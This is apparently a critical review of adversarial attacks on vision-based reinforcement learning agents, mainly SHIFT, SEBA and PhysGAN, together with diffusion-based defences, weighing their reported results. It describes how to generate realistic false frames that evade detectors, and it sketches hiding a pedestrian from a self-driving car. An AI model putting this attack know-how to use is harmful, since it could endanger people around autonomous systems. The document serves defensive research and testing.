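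The table gives average returns when each pixel could change by at most 8/255. SimBA is a black-box pixel attack made for classifiers. The last two columns come from versions of SEBA with one part removed or changed.

| Task | No attack | PGD | SimBA | SEBA | No discriminator | Critic trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859.3 | 150.7 | 52.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 19.3 |
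| Walker Walk | 944.3 | 342.8 | 68.8 | 35.7 | 22.6 | 118.1 |
| Walker Run | 718.2 | 118.4 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 60.3 |
| Reacher Hard | 870.9 | 232.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.0 |
| Hopper Stand | 849.6 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 10.8 |
| FID | – | 109.4 | 78.1 | 62.4 | 97.2 | 60.7 |

SEBA left the agents with less than 4% of their normal return on every task. Removing the discriminator made the images less similar to real ones, as measured by FID, but had little effect on the return. The discriminator therefore made the images more realistic, as intended, and the critic caused most of the drop in return.

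The last column supports the point about shifting distributions. Training the critic on clean images instead of altered ones weakened the attack, and the agents kept at least three times as much return on every task. They still kept no more than 13% of their normal return.

SimBA's results are harder to reconcile with the view that attacks on agents must plan ahead. It attacks one frame at a time, yet it cut the agent's return to at most about 7% of normal. It altered every frame, so it did not need to choose when to attack. It also queried the agent 400 times per step, which would be impractical against a moving robot. SEBA's clearest advantage over SimBA is therefore its speed during an attack.

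On three Atari games, SEBA lowered the return from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. PA-AD, which had access to the agent's gradients, lowered it further in all three.

SEBA does not meet all of Sun and colleagues' requirements. Its perturbation limit of 8/255 is too small to remove a pedestrian, and its discriminator scores single images, so nothing in its loss keeps neighbouring frames consistent. Its main tests also use agents without the defences that SHIFT was designed to break. However, SEBA does show that a GAN can be trained to lower an agent's long-term return. It appeared in November 2025, probably too late for Sun and colleagues to consider.

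### One roadside sign for many frames

*PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) keeps its attack consistent over time by putting it on a physical object. Its GAN designs a single roadside advertisement meant to mislead a steering model for as long as the car is approaching. The printed sign does not change, so the car sees the same design in every frame, from different distances and angles.

The generator receives features from a slice of 20 video frames, which it obtains through the steering model's own convolutional layers. A geometric mapping then places the new sign in each frame at the right size and angle. The discriminator compares the new sign with the original, and the attack loss is

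$$\beta \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ell\big(f(X_{\text{orig}}),\, f(X_{\text{adv}})\big)\Big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between the steering angles for the original and altered slices. The loss falls as the angles move apart.

Kong and colleagues compared PhysGAN with a version of FGSM that also altered only the sign but used just the middle frame. Against NVIDIA's Dave-2 steering model, the mean squared steering error across seven scenes ranged from 67 to 150 for PhysGAN and from 3 to 16 for the single-frame attack. Part of the gap may be because FGSM takes only one step, but the result fits the expectation that a change designed for one frame will often fail in the others.

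In a test with a printed McDonald's sign, the steering error averaged about 4.8 degrees over 20 frames and reached 19.17 degrees in the last one, when the sign appeared largest. All the errors were in the same direction, so they would tend to add up. The 19.17-degree figure comes from that single frame, although the paper's introduction describes it as an error in the average steering angle.

Most of these tests used recorded driving, so the steering errors could not change what the camera recorded next. Kong and colleagues also ran a small road test in which a human driver turned the wheel to imitate the calculated errors. With PhysGAN's sign, the car, travelling at 5 miles per hour, went 1.5 metres off course and reached the kerb after 10 seconds. No other sign they tested led it to the kerb, though one from an earlier attack pulled it 1.09 metres off course. This test is only a rough substitute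 for letting the model drive, because the driver's reactions may differ from the model's once the car has left its lane.

PhysGAN's loss measures steering error, not return, so an error on an empty road counts as much as one beside a pedestrian. The steering model was also trained on the angles that human drivers chose, not by reinforcement learning, so every frame has a correct answer. PhysGAN therefore shows that a GAN can learn from video and produce a consistent attack, but not that it can plan for long-term harm.

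### Testing the claim fairly

Each of these attacks supplies something that AdvGAN lacks, but none combines all the properties that Sun and colleagues want.

| Attack | Discriminator | Trained on long-term reward | Consistent over time | Can change decisive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Yes | No | Not required | No, as tested |
| Tretschk and colleagues' network | No | Yes | Not required | No |
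| PhysGAN | Yes | No | Yes, through one fixed sign | No, changes only the sign |
| SEBA | Yes | Yes | Not required | No |

A tester could find out whether GANs themselves are the obstacle by training a GAN and a diffusion model on the same episodes, with the same history as input and the same estimate of the return. Both attacks should alter the same number of frames and be tested against the same defended agents. The tester would then compare the agents' returns and how often people or a detector spot the attack in whole clips. If the GAN did as well as the diffusion model, the earlier failures would come from the objectives. If it did worse, the tester should check whether it can produce rare but important scenes, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

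## Testing an agent with realistic false observations

Most tests of agents that act on images allow only small pixel changes. Diffusion models can now remove much of the noise these changes add, so some newer attacks show the agent a clean, believable picture of something untrue. One of these is SHIFT, a diffusion attack by Sun and colleagues, which lowers returns where standard pixel attacks fail. The evidence that nobody would notice the attack is weaker.

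### Norm-bounded attacks and the defences that remove them

The FGSM attack on game screens that Sandy Huang and colleagues published in 2017 worked on agents trained with three different algorithms, according to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is the false observation $\tilde{s}$, and the attacker's reward is the agent's loss:

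$$\tilde{R}(s,\tilde{s}) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\,R(s,a).$$

The adversary's search is very large because each action is a whole image. PA-AD reduces it by learning only the direction of the change, while a separate "actor" computes the pixel values. The false observation is still usually limited to an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the true state, a limit that *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adopts from six earlier papers.

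Pixel noise can help the defender by producing frames that the game cannot. In Pong, for example, a white bar always has a grey value of 236, but PGD with a limit of 15/255 changes it to values between 221 and 251 (Sun and Zheng, 2024, *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*). A diffusion model trained on ordinary frames can therefore remove the noise.

Their defence, DP-DQN, adds a little noise to each frame and then denoises it, producing a set $M$ of possible true frames. The agent picks the action with the best worst case:

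$$a = \arg\max_{a}\,\min_{m \in M} Q(m,a).$$

Suppose $M$ contains two frames of a road. Moving forward is worth 5 in the first frame and 1 in the second, while waiting is worth 3 in the first and 2 in the second. The agent waits, because the worst value of waiting, 2, is higher than the worst value of moving, 1.

Pong scores range from −21 to 21. Under the PA-AD attack with a limit of 15/255, an undefended agent scored −21 and DP-DQN scored 19.3. DP-DQN's denoising alone scored 18.8 and its worst-case rule alone scored −21, so almost all the protection came from the diffusion model.

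Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, also use the agent's history. Their diffusion model estimates the current state from the noisy observation, the last action and its own earlier estimates:

$$\hat{s}_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t,\ a_{t-1},\ \hat{s}_1,\dots,\hat{s}_{t-1}).$$

If earlier estimates place a ball at positions 38 and 40, the model can predict that it will be near 42 and discard a smear at 47. One bad estimate can spoil the next, so Yang and Xu also train the model on sequences in which it must rely on its own estimates. They designed DMBP for short lists of numbers, such as a robot's joint positions, and Sun and colleagues later applied it to images. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports two practical weaknesses: DMBP needs the true initial state, and users must set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each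 type and scale of noise.

Sun and colleagues call both defences history-based, but DP-DQN as first published denoises each frame without using history. In 2024, Sun and Zheng, who also co-wrote the SHIFT paper, thought a defence would need to combine history with diffusion only if the attacker changed a frame's meaning as well as its pixels.

The norm-bounded attacks tested may also have been too weak. Diffusion purifiers for classifiers looked robust until researchers attacked them with gradients computed through the whole denoising process, and Sun and colleagues report no such attack on DP-DQN or DMBP.

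### Rotations, matched trajectories and misleading opponents

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) changed the whole screen without using the agent's policy. The changes included blur, small rotations and shifts, and adjustments to brightness and contrast. They lowered returns about as effectively as norm-bounded attacks while keeping the frames closer to the originals on a perceptual measure. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites evidence that policies trained in different environments are sensitive to similar directions, which may explain why the attacker does not need the policy.

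Sun and colleagues tested these changes in Pong on an undefended DQN agent, SA-DQN, and DMBP. SA-DQN is trained to avoid changing its action under small perturbations.

| Change to the screen | DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

DMBP had trained only on clean frames here. For larger rotations and shifts, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned its diffusion model on rotated and shifted frames, after which DMBP scored 20 and 18.8. They did not fine-tune it against SHIFT in a similar way, so the comparison makes SHIFT look stronger relative to Korkmaz's attacks.

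Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, focus on the whole trajectory. If $h$ is the sequence of observations and actions in an episode, a perfect illusory attack satisfies

$$P_{\text{attack}}(h) = P_{\text{clean}}(h).$$

If half of all episodes are under attack, a detector that uses only $h$ has an accuracy of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + d)$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of $h$ with and without the attack. For a perfect illusory attack $d = 0$, so the detector can do no better than chance.

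For example, the goal in a room may be equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the attacker may always draw it on the wrong side. The agent still sees the goal on the left in half of all episodes, and then sees itself walk up to it. Nothing in the images reveals the attack, although a touch sensor would. The change to each frame can be large. Sun and colleagues state that illusory attacks do not scale to high-dimensional images, a limitation they want SHIFT to overcome.

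An attacker can also mislead an agent without altering its observations. Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained adversarial policies, which are opponents that learn to exploit a particular agent. According to Sun and colleagues, such an opponent can easily beat a well-trained agent in a zero-sum game. On the road, a driver who signals a turn and then continues straight might trick a self-driving car into pulling out. The car's camera shows exactly what happened, so a denoiser has nothing to remove. The attacker must act in the environment but does not need access to the camera. A good result against false frames therefore does not show that an agent can handle a misleading opponent.

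### What counts as a believable false frame

Sun and colleagues replace the norm limit with five definitions. In the table, $s$ is the true state, $\tilde{s}$ the false one, $o_i$ what the agent observed at step $i$, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are thresholds.

| Property | Condition | Example in Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Some policy can reach the state from the start of the game | Any frame the game can show |
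| Realistic | The distance from $\tilde{s}$ to the nearest valid state is at most $\delta_1$ | A game frame with slight blur |
| Semantics-changing | A valid state nearest to $\tilde{s}$ differs from $s$ | A frame with an extra car |
| History-aligned | A valid state nearest to $\tilde{s}$ could follow the last $k$ observations | Each car moves on at its normal speed |
| Trajectory-faithful | $\sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1}\lVert o_i - s_i\rVert_2 \le \delta_2$ | Recent frames differ from the truth by one car |

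Some of these conditions are weaker than they sound. A frame that moves a distant car by one pixel is "semantics-changing" even if the best action stays the same. History alignment allows any next state with a probability above zero, even one in a million.

An attacker cannot list all the valid states of a game with image observations, so Sun and colleagues estimate realism with an autoencoder, history alignment with a distance between consecutive frames, and faithfulness with SSIM and LPIPS.

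### How SHIFT generates a frame

The attacker first records frames and actions from a clean copy of the environment. A diffusion model then learns to generate the next frame from the history $\tau_{t-1}$, which contains the last four frames and actions. Training omits the history from 10% of examples, so the same network also learns to generate frames without it. During an attack, SHIFT blends the two noise predictions:

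$$\epsilon_i = \Gamma_1\,\epsilon_\theta(\tilde{s}_t^{\,i}, i, \tau_{t-1}) + (1-\Gamma_1)\,\epsilon_\theta(\tilde{s}_t^{\,i}, i).$$

Here $t$ is the game step and $i$ is the denoising step. SHIFT uses five denoising steps, and the weight on history, $\Gamma_1$, rises from 0.3 to 0.8 as the frame becomes clearer.

With history alone, the model would produce something close to the true next frame, which would not mislead the agent. SHIFT therefore also uses the agent's action-value function, moving the mean $\mu_i$ of each denoising step to

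$$\mu_i - \sigma_i^2\,\nabla_{\tilde{s}_t^{\,i}}\log Q^\pi\big(s_t,\ \pi(\tilde{s}_t^{\,i})\big),$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of that step. The agent chooses its action from the false frame, but $Q^\pi$ values that action in the true state. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead, and braking is worth 10 while driving on is worth 1. Lowering $Q^\pi$ pushes the frame towards one that makes the agent drive on. Removing the pedestrian is one way to achieve this, although no term in the formula mentions pedestrians.

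The theory behind this formula is loose. The proof treats $Q^\pi$ as a probability and reverses the sign of the gradient at the end. The logarithm is also undefined when $Q^\pi$ is negative, as it can be when an agent is losing at Pong. Sun and colleagues' algorithm avoids the problem by using the gradient of $Q^\pi$ itself. A simpler justification for that version is that it aims at frames that are probable under

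$$p(\tilde{s}_t \mid \tau_{t-1})\,\exp\big(-\lambda\,Q^\pi(s_t, \pi(\tilde{s}_t))\big),$$

which favours frames that both fit the history and lead to a low return, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

Strong guidance can make a frame look unrealistic, so SHIFT also uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a frame and rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained only on clean frames, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly. After each denoising step, SHIFT adjusts the frame to lower the rebuilding error, $\lVert\tilde{s} - \mathrm{AE}(\tilde{s})\rVert_2$.

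SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a frame, compared with 0.02 seconds for PGD and about 5 seconds for another diffusion model that Sun and colleagues tried. It can therefore keep up with an agent that makes at most five decisions per second on similar hardware.

### SHIFT-O, SHIFT-I and "25% frequency"

SHIFT has two versions, which differ in the history they give the diffusion model. SHIFT-O uses the true recent frames, so most of the scene stays accurate. In Freeway, for example, it adds a car that makes the agent slow down. SHIFT-I uses the frames the agent has seen, including false ones, and omits the last action so that the model is less constrained. Its false frames build up into an imaginary sequence of events. In AirSim, a driving simulator, SHIFT-I can make the agent act as if it had already passed a crossing that is still ahead.

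Both versions can limit how often they use the action values to mislead the agent. At each step, SHIFT calculates how much the choice of action matters:

$$\omega(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

With an attack frequency of 25%, SHIFT attacks when $\omega(s)$ is in the top quarter of values so far, unless it has used up its quota. If the action values range from 1 to 10 at a crossing and from 9.5 to 10 on an empty road, $\omega$ is 9 at the crossing and 0.5 on the road, so SHIFT attacks at the crossing rather than on the road.

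The 25% means something different for each version. In an episode of 200 steps, SHIFT-O alters at most 50 frames, and the agent sees the true frame at the other steps. SHIFT-I also uses the action values on at most 50 frames, but it keeps generating false frames between them, because returning to the true frame would make the car suddenly jump back to before the crossing. The agent may therefore see false frames for almost the whole episode. Testers should report the share of false frames separately from the share on which the attack uses the action values.

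The unguided frames may also cause much of the damage. Against DMBP in Freeway, SHIFT-I reduced the return to 13.8 at a frequency of 15%, but only to 19.2 at 100%. This result contradicts Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the damage grows with frequency. One possible explanation is that an agent does badly whenever the game on its screen no longer matches the real one. Sun and colleagues could have tested this explanation by starting from a true history and generating every later frame without guidance, but they report no such control.

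### Results in Freeway and AirSim

The table shows results against DP-DQN in Freeway, with every frame attacked. The frame-to-frame distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next.

| Attack | Return | Actions changed | Autoencoder error | Frame-to-frame distance (×10⁻³) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.002 |
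| PGD, limit 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.167 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.035 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.018 |

Rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O but did less damage, probably because it takes no account of what each mistake costs.

Sun and Zheng found that an agent that always moves forward in Freeway, whatever the screen shows, scores about 21. Under SHIFT-O, DP-DQN scored 21.8, so seeing the screen hardly helped it. Under SHIFT-I, it scored only half as much as the agent that ignores the screen. In this game, a defender could limit the damage by moving forward whenever it suspected an attack, but a self-driving car has no such safe default.

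In AirSim, the undefended agent scored 40.3 without an attack. Under SHIFT-O, DP-DQN scored 18.8 and DMBP scored 20.8. Under SHIFT-I, they scored 4.8 and 6.2. These are large losses, but Sun and colleagues report no PGD or rotation results for AirSim, so a simpler attack might have worked as well. They also reduced the camera images to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, and removing a pedestrian convincingly from a full-size colour image would be harder.

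A second driving task, Highway, allows a fairer comparison because the results include the defended agent's score without an attack. With DMBP, that score was 22.5, and it fell to 16.8 under an existing attack that tries to change the agent's action as much as possible, to 4.4 under SHIFT-O and to 2.5 under SHIFT-I.

### Does SHIFT cut the reward by more than half?

Sun and colleagues claim that SHIFT can break all known defences and reduce reward by more than 50% in various environments. Their main results cover six environments, each with one undefended agent and five defended ones. They tested each agent against both versions of SHIFT at frequencies of 100% and 25%, which gives 144 average returns. The table shows how many of the six agents lost more than half of the undefended agent's normal score.

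| Environment | SHIFT-O, 100% | SHIFT-O, 25% | SHIFT-I, 100% | SHIFT-I, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeway | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Doom | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| AirSim | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| BankHeist | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| RoadRunner | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The loss exceeds 50% in 118 of the 144 cases, but in only 8 of the 24 Freeway cases. In Freeway, it never exceeds 50% for two of the defended agents, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN. SHIFT-O at 25% also causes a loss of 50% or less in most of the Doom and AirSim cases. The claim therefore holds for many combinations of attack, defence and environment, but a tester can't assume it holds for a new one.

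Four of the AirSim averages below the halfway mark are within 0.7 points of it. Their standard deviations range from 6.6 to 17.5 over ten runs, so the true averages could be on either side of the mark.

The undefended agent's score is also the wrong baseline for a defended agent, but it is the only one in the main results. Defences often reduce the reward somewhat even when nobody attacks. In Sun and Zheng's own tests, DP-DQN scored 28.8 or 31.2 in Freeway without an attack, depending on the diffusion model, while the undefended agent in the SHIFT paper scored 34.1. SHIFT-O's result of 21.8 is a loss of 36% from 34.1, but 24% from 28.8. SHIFT-I's loss is above 60% from either baseline.

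### How hard the frames are to detect

In Sun and colleagues' results, rotation and weak PGD both have a lower frame-to-frame distance than either version of SHIFT, and weak PGD also has a lower LPIPS than SHIFT-I. These results contradict their claim that both versions of SHIFT are stealthier than the other attacks on every measure.

SHIFT has by far the lowest autoencoder error. This is weak evidence of realism, because SHIFT adjusts each frame to lower the error of that same autoencoder. A fairer test would use a separately trained autoencoder.

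A low frame-to-frame distance is also weak evidence that a sequence is possible. A frozen screen has a distance of zero, even when the cars should be moving. Sun and colleagues built two detectors from this distance, one that raises an alarm after three unusual steps in a row and one that adds up small deviations over time. Both missed SHIFT, but they also missed the one-degree rotation and the one-pixel shift.

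Another test used DIRE, a method for recognizing images made by diffusion models. It adds noise to an image, denoises it with a diffusion model and measures how much the image has changed. Real images usually change more than generated ones. The detector caught at least 95% of ordinary diffusion frames but less than 5% of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues suggest that guidance from the action values moves SHIFT's frames away from what the diffusion model would normally produce, so they change as much as real images do. The detector had trained only on clean and ordinary diffusion frames, and a defender who knew about SHIFT could add its frames to the training data.

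Sun and colleagues report no study of whether people notice the false frames. SHIFT-O's frames may be easier to notice because, as they acknowledge, it can make an object disappear suddenly.

### The three-way trade-off

Sun and colleagues argue that current attacks can achieve only two of three goals.

| Attack | Changes the meaning | Fits the observed history | Stays close to the true frames |
|---|---|---|---|
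| Small pixel noise | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

They call this a "fundamental trilemma" but do not prove that it is unavoidable, and they describe finding an attack that does better on all three as an open problem. The trilemma is best read as a summary of existing attacks.

Their definitions seem to allow an attack that meets all three goals, at least briefly. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb may either wait or step into the road. The pedestrian steps out, but the attacker shows the agent a frame in which they are still waiting. That frame fits the history, differs from the true one by only a few pixels and changes the best action. The deception gets harder to maintain as the car approaches and the pedestrian fills more of the image, but a second or two may be enough to cause a crash. A defender therefore cannot assume that every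 harmful change will leave a visible inconsistency.

### What the attacker needs, and work from 2026

In SHIFT, the attacker sees the true state in real time, can replace the agent's observation, and knows the policy, the action values and any defence. The attacker also needs a clean copy of the environment and must train a new diffusion model for each environment. Even with the same model, Sun and colleagues used different guidance strengths for different defences in Pong, Freeway and Doom. Developers testing their own agent have all of this access, but an outsider usually would not, so SHIFT's results are better evidence of how an agent can fail than of how likely such an attack is.

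*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes the attacker has much less access. The attacker learns from recordings of safe behaviour and does not query the target while training a substitute policy or searching for perturbations. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. *CIVA* (2026) targets agents that use a visual world model.

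Training an agent against false observations is also difficult. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that overly strong attacks can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while weak ones produce little robustness. SHIFT-I could easily be too strong for training, because if the false frames no longer depend on the true state, no policy can do better than one that ignores the screen.

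A second sensor that the attacker does not control would help more in that case. Sun and colleagues note that a single true observation can expose SHIFT-I if it arrives before the harm is done. SHIFT-O would be harder to catch this way, because its frames match the true ones almost everywhere and the second sensor would have to cover the part that changed.
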